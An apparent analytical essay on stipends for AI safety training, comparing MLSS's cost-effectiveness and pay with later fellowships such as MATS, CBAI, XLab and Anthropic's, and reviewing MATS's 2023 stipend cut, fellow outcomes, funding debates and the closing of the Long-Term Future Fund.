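CAIS tested how sensitive its results were to its assumptions. Changing wages, fixed costs and job prospects made little difference. Changing the discount rate greatly altered all the scores but mostly didn't change the ranking, though the student group could come first or joint last. The estimates of how relevant each research topic was were much less certain. CAIS said that two reasonable views of relevance could lead to results a thousandfold apart, so the number 19 means little by itself. The claim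 that MLSS did much less per dollar than the scholarship is more reliable, but it would also be wrong if CAIS misjudged what each group of students would otherwise have worked on.

Comparisons with estimates from elsewhere are even harder. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* evaluates a program in which newcomers do research in teams. In the comments, its author assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten QARYs. That gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, which the author thought was similar to CAIS's estimate for MLSS. It is about 17 times the final figure for MLSS, whose total value was less than the ten QARYs the author assumed for one new researcher.

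### What the stipends bought

None of this settles whether CAIS should have paid the students, because the model compares whole programs, each with its own teaching, applicants and costs, and has no unpaid version of MLSS. Stipends for 55 students would have used about $250,000 of the $330,000 budget. Even if all of those students had taken part unpaid, the score would have risen only to about 78, still far below the scholarship's 340. The scholarship itself consists almost entirely of payments to students. The low score for MLSS is therefore poor evidence against stipends in general.

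The missing comparison depends on how many graduates would not have taken part without the stipend. With Woodside's figure of 30, each additional graduate cost up to $9,450. That is about twice the stipend, because CAIS also paid the 33 who would have taken part anyway. The table shows how this cost rises if the true number is below 30. Its last column is based on CAIS's estimate of 0.12 QARYs per student and on the assumption that students who needed the money were as promising as the rest.

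| Graduates who depended on the stipend | Stipends paid per additional graduate | QARYs per $1 million of stipends |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $9,450 | 12 |
| 20 | $14,175 | 8 |
| 15 | $18,900 | 6 |
| 10 | $28,350 | 4 |
| 5 | $56,700 | 2 |

The cost of an additional graduate rises slowly at first, then very fast, as more of the 30 are assumed to be wrong about what they would have done. It is still less than the cost of a semester at many American universities if a third were wrong, but more than a year's salary for many graduates if five in six were. On CAIS's estimates the stipends look like a poor use of money in every row, mostly because CAIS expected so little from each student. A donor who thinks the typical graduate was worth ten times as much would put the first row at about 120.

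Paying only the students who needed it would have cost $4,500 for each additional graduate, or $135,000 for 30. But CAIS would have had to identify those students, and applicants would have had a reason to exaggerate their need.

The stipends may have added few or no graduates, because CAIS might have filled the class without them. Before the program began, Woodside told an applicant that the number of places would depend partly on how many teaching assistants he could recruit. CAIS had more than 450 applicants for about 100 places. If half of them would not have applied without the stipend, roughly the share among the graduates, around 225 would have remained, enough to fill the class twice. The benefit of the stipends would then have been that CAIS could choose from a larger pool. The value of that depends on whether the students who needed the stipend were better than those who would have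 taken their places, and Woodside's survey has no information about the people CAIS turned away.

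## Paid AI safety training from 2023 to 2026

By the summer of 2023 CAIS was paying participants $500 to take a beginners' course, a ninth of what MLSS had offered. Other organisations later paid newcomers to AI safety far more than $500, but nearly always for research. Most of their programs are research fellowships, in which participants do a research project under a mentor instead of taking a course.

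### Who pays, and for what

MATS will run a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London from January 2027. It is offering fellows $6,400 a month, along with housing, meals, travel and money for computing. Applicants must be at least 18 but need no experience in AI safety.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), based beside Harvard, runs a smaller program. Its 2026 summer fellowship paid $10,000 for nine weeks and housed people from outside Cambridge, according to Ogar (2026), in *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*. Undergraduates could apply, but CBAI could not sponsor visas. Its spring fellowship paid $8,000 for ten weeks (*Research Fellow (Spring 2026)*), and CBAI planned to take at most 15 people. The University of Chicago's XLab offered students and early-career researchers $10,000 and a dorm room for ten weeks of research on AI safety or nuclear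 security, according to *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*.

The AI company Anthropic pays much more than any of these, giving its fellows $3,850 a week for four months of full-time research, nearly eight times the weekly rate at MLSS. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the total at a little over $65,000. Applicants must be fluent in the programming language Python and have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, but they need no PhD, publications or earlier work in machine learning.

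Undergraduates could in principle apply to Anthropic's program too. At launch, Anthropic said fellows could continue their coursework if they still spent 40 hours a week on research, which few students could manage during term. The careers office at USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school in Los Angeles, recommended the program to recent and soon-to-be graduates. More than 35% of past fellows have gone on to work full-time at Anthropic, so the company is partly paying for a long job trial, which makes the money more like a wage than the MLSS stipend was.

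Outside Anthropic, the stipends were not extravagant by the standards of university research. The University of Maryland paid undergraduates $8,000, without housing, for ten weeks of research on trustworthy AI, a neighbouring field, according to *Interdisciplinary AI summer undergrad research opportunity* (2026). The summer fellowships at XLab and CBAI paid 25% to 40% more per week, and housing widened the gap.

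| Program | Stipend per week | Paid activity | Open to undergraduates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLSS, summer 2022 | $500 | Course | Yes |
| Maryland, summer 2026 | $800 | Research | Yes |
| XLab, summer 2026 | $1,000 | Research | Yes |
| CBAI, summer 2026 | $1,111 | Research | Yes |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $1,600 | Research | Yes, from age 18 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $3,850 | Research | Not excluded, but full-time for four months |

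The figure for MATS counts a month as four weeks, as MATS itself did when it set its stipend in 2023.

These programs are less open to beginners than the last column suggests. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of that round. Three quarters of the applicants chose the experimental research track, where research skills made up 50% of the main score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience in a distant field counted for only 60% of its value. In its call for summer 2025 applicants, MATS described its ideal applicant as someone with technical research experience, generally at postgraduate level, or a background suited to policy work. An outstanding undergraduate can still get in, but a student who has never trained a neural network, as some at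 MLSS had not, has very little chance.

### Where beginners learn

Beginners mostly start with student groups and online courses. At Harvard, the student group AISST runs the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, mainly for Harvard students. At MIT, MAIA holds weekend retreats with AISST and runs deep learning bootcamps with CBAI between semesters. At Columbia, CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* is a weekly discussion with dinner provided and no work outside the meetings. These groups advertise teaching, company and sometimes food, but not pay.

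Some programs let students try research without committing to a full-time placement. SPAR matches people with mentors for part-time remote projects. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub flies students to Britain for a week in July to start a project, which they continue remotely until September.

Most of this training fits around a job. No current program appears to pay undergraduates for the kind of full-time study MLSS funded, although a small one could easily go unnoticed.

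The closest substitute for MLSS is the roughly five-week training phase that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, runs for applicants who want him as their MATS mentor. For the winter 2026 round, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the pay at $4,200 to $4,800, and even people he then turned down received it. In the winter of 2023–24 he took 30 people into this phase and kept ten, so for the other 20 it was, like MLSS, a course that did not lead to a place in MATS. But Nanda also uses the phase to choose people for one of the most competitive fellowships in the field, so it is of little use to a real beginner.

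MATS used to pay for this kind of training more widely. In 2023 all of its participants began with four weeks of online training, for which MATS had historically paid $6,000. The following winter, it replaced this training with discussions during the research program, except for Nanda's group.

### How MATS cut its stipend

The best-documented decision about pay in these programs is the 2023 cut to MATS stipends. Scholars received $40 an hour that summer, but MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, reduced this to $30 for the winter program. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives the reasons.

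MATS had asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have taken part unpaid. Among the others, the average was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour. MATS settled on $4,800 a month because it would have satisfied 85% of the alumni and was more than comparable academic programs paid. Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, then adopted the same rate for its winter programs.

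Some alumni said they had named such low figures because they had savings, other funding or a job to go back to, valued the free housing and food, or had expected to earn little while changing careers. One would have come unpaid but thought the stipend showed that the program was serious and meant for serious people. The high figure on the Ugandan leaflets had instead suggested a lack of seriousness.

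MATS made the cut to admit more people, because it was short of funds that winter and could not take as many scholars as its mentors wanted. It estimated that the lower rate made room for about 18 more, in a cohort of 63. That is roughly what a fixed stipend budget would allow, since the money needed to pay 63 people at $30 an hour would pay only 47 at $40. Each extra scholar also needed a bed, a desk and a mentor's time, so the saving on stipends could not have covered their full cost.

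Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that they surveyed only people who had accepted the old rate of $40 and already knew how much they had gained from the program. The survey therefore missed anyone who had stayed away because $40 was too little. They argue that this problem would arise at any stipend, which is correct but does not make the survey better at predicting who would stay away at $30. Based on their answers, about one in seven alumni would have done so. The report mentions one person who had not applied but would have for more money.

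The cut's effect on the number of applicants is unclear. MATS received 429 applications for the winter program. A few months later, its staff said in a comment that 1,331 people had applied for the next two programs, and by summer 2026 a single program attracted 2,203. Applications kept growing despite the lower stipend, but MATS was becoming better known and interest in AI was rising quickly, so they might have grown even faster at $40.

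Students were 30% of MATS scholars in the summer of 2023, according to MATS's report on that cohort, and 48% in the winter. A pay cut could have this effect, because it matters more to someone who would have to leave a good salary than to a student. However, 16 of the 23 mentors were also new, and mentors chose their own scholars.

Quality is even harder to compare. The mentors thought 77% of the winter scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. On average, they rated the case for supporting a scholar's further research at 8.1 out of 10. Those are good ratings, but they don't show the effect of the cut without equivalent ratings from the summer.

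The mentors also rated their scholars' commitment to reducing the risks of AI, the quality that critics of stipends worry about most. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of the scholars scored at least 6. A rating of 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated by the risks but might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. Many of the mentors worked at leading AI companies, and one commenter still worried that scholars wanted to join those companies for the prestige. MATS staff replied that 63% of the scholars who scored 5 or lower had a mentor at such a company, compared with 27% of the rest. They took this to mean that company mentors judged more strictly, had less committed scholars, or both. The difference suggests that the prospect of a well-paid job afterwards may attract people with mixed motives more than a stipend of $30 an hour does.

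MATS kept the rate at $30 an hour for about two years. It paid $12,000 for ten weeks in summer 2025 and $14,400 for 12 weeks the next winter. It raised the stipend slightly, to $15,000 for 12 weeks, in its call for summer 2026 and listed $5,000 a month in its call for autumn. MATS now offers $6,400 a month, or $40 an hour. This matches the rate before the cut, though inflation has made it worth less. MATS did not give a reason when it announced the new figure, but competition is a plausible one, since Anthropic pays about $96 an hour for similar work.

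### What happened to the fellows

More is known about what became of research fellows than of MLSS graduates. The fellows' outcomes look encouraging, but it is unclear how much the stipend contributed to them.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the broadest dataset, covering the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. The two largest groups were 218 people from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which works on AI policy. About 80% of the 647 seemed to be working in AI safety. Around 4.5% were at the companies building the most advanced AI but outside their safety teams.

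Clay warned that the 80% was a rough figure he had produced quickly with AI tools and his own judgement, and told a surprised commenter that he had used no formal definition of working in AI safety. Two features of the dataset also suggest that the figure is too high. It includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. It also includes some people who were still on a fellowship at the time.

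The analysis is more reliable on people who do several fellowships. Of the 647 fellows, 12.4% had done another fellowship before and 11.1% did another afterwards. Clay thought it was inefficient for fellows to do another one afterwards, because these programs are supposed to lead directly to a job. A commenter replied that some people need six months to change careers instead of three. The 12.4% figure is probably too low, because people tend to leave less prestigious programs off their profiles. Clay still found 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, so at least some fellows had used the part-time programs as a first step.

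MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports 123 replies, no more than the number of people MATS had admitted in two of its eight cohorts by then. People who were still engaged or had done well were more likely to reply. Of the 106 respondents whose results are broken down by cohort, about 64% had published something since the program. The employment figures are unusable because they show 94% of the most recent group working for an AI safety organisation and 100% working for a leading AI company.

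The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them, and the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The stipend is not among the answers listed, but some alumni could attend only because of it, and they could hardly have gained these benefits without attending.

Ten respondents came from the last cohort before the pay cut, which earned $40 an hour, and seven of them had published. Another ten came from the first cohort paid $30, counting those who stayed for its extension, and all ten had published. The difference could easily be chance, since the groups were small and the respondents were self-selected.

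None of this separates the effect of the pay from the effects of mentoring and selection. Everyone in a MATS cohort was offered the same hourly rate, worked with a mentor and had beaten most of the other applicants. Many would have done well anyway. When the winter 2023–24 scholars were asked what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% chose alignment research on their own and 13% chose alignment research with another mentor. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Clay said that he did not yet know how to work out how many would have entered the field without a fellowship, a question he called the "golden egg". In 2026, MATS offered places to 126 people and put 63 on its waiting list. Comparing the two groups' careers would give some idea of the value of a place, but not of the stipend alone.

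### The argument about money returns

FTX's collapse ended the 2022 debate without settling it. The debate resumed when employees of AI companies, many of them sympathetic to effective altruism, began to get rich. On 10 December 2025, jenn argued in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* that the movement had never worked out how abundant money affects a community that runs on trust. The post repeated CitizenTen's April 2022 warning about people who feign concern to get grants. It added that the problems had never really gone away and might grow quickly when large sums arrived again. In the comments, jenn predicted that the new donors would be dozens or perhaps hundreds of engineers, many able to give away around a million dollars a year.

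One commenter thought there was no need to prepare for this. They expected wealthy donors to give mostly to established charities directly, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had managed their own giving, and noted that nobody knew whether Anthropic would go public. Funders have since begun preparing for a large influx of money. In August 2026 EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, cited an estimate from Nan Ransohoff's article *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy* that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give. It is unclear how much of this will reach student programs.

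Another commenter worried more about donors' financial incentives than about students faking an interest to get a free trip. Donors who hold shares in AI companies have a reason not to fund campaigns to pause AI development, and charities that hope for their money have a reason not to argue for a pause. The commenter suggested that organisations disclose how much of their funding comes from such donors, and that some organisations cap it.

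This is a stronger version of Rosenfeld's worry about sincere people's reasoning. Unlike a student at MLSS, someone who is paid $3,850 a week by Anthropic and hopes to be hired there has an obvious incentive not to conclude that the company should stop what it is doing. The research can still be good, and mentors can check it, but selecting people for ability does nothing to reduce this incentive.

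In May 2026 a post called *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* raised the concern about fakers again. Its author had seen Ransohoff's article shared widely, and asked whether it was wise to advertise such sums so publicly. Like jenn, the author quoted CitizenTen and offered no new evidence that people were faking. Someone who builds EA groups replied that the word "vultures" insulted both the birds and people who are sensibly looking for funding. This person shared the author's alarm about the movement's culture, but recommended investing heavily in grantmaking so that scrutiny keeps up with the money.

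That advice is sensible for research fellowships. MATS already puts applicants through several rounds of assessment, and research ability is difficult to fake. The advice is harder to apply to beginners, who have done little work to assess. A commenter on jenn's post proposed funding people who can show they have done some original work on the problem. That would exclude many opportunists, but also most of the students MLSS was meant for. Careful vetting is also expensive relative to a grant of a few thousand dollars, and the weekly grading at MLSS was a cheaper check.

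### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund, which Woodside had mentioned as a source of funding for independent study, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totaling just under $35 million. In August 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping down and closing the fund.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons. Other funders now make many grants for AI safety, including for people changing careers, and the managers had other work they considered more valuable. He also said that some of the grants he was most excited about, such as grants to individuals, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative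 AI Fund.

The successor, run by EA Funds, has different priorities. EA Funds argues in the launch post that the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people, including fellowships, courses and grants for learning new skills, but mainly lacks organisations to employ them. The new fund therefore concentrates on people who are starting something. EA Funds' description fits the field as a whole, but the best-paid programs are for people who can already do research, and courses for beginners rarely pay participants.

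The fund has not ruled out supporting students. It accepts applications from individuals at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page still lists training for researchers as something it supports. But its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and a summer of study at the MLSS rate would cost less than $5,000.
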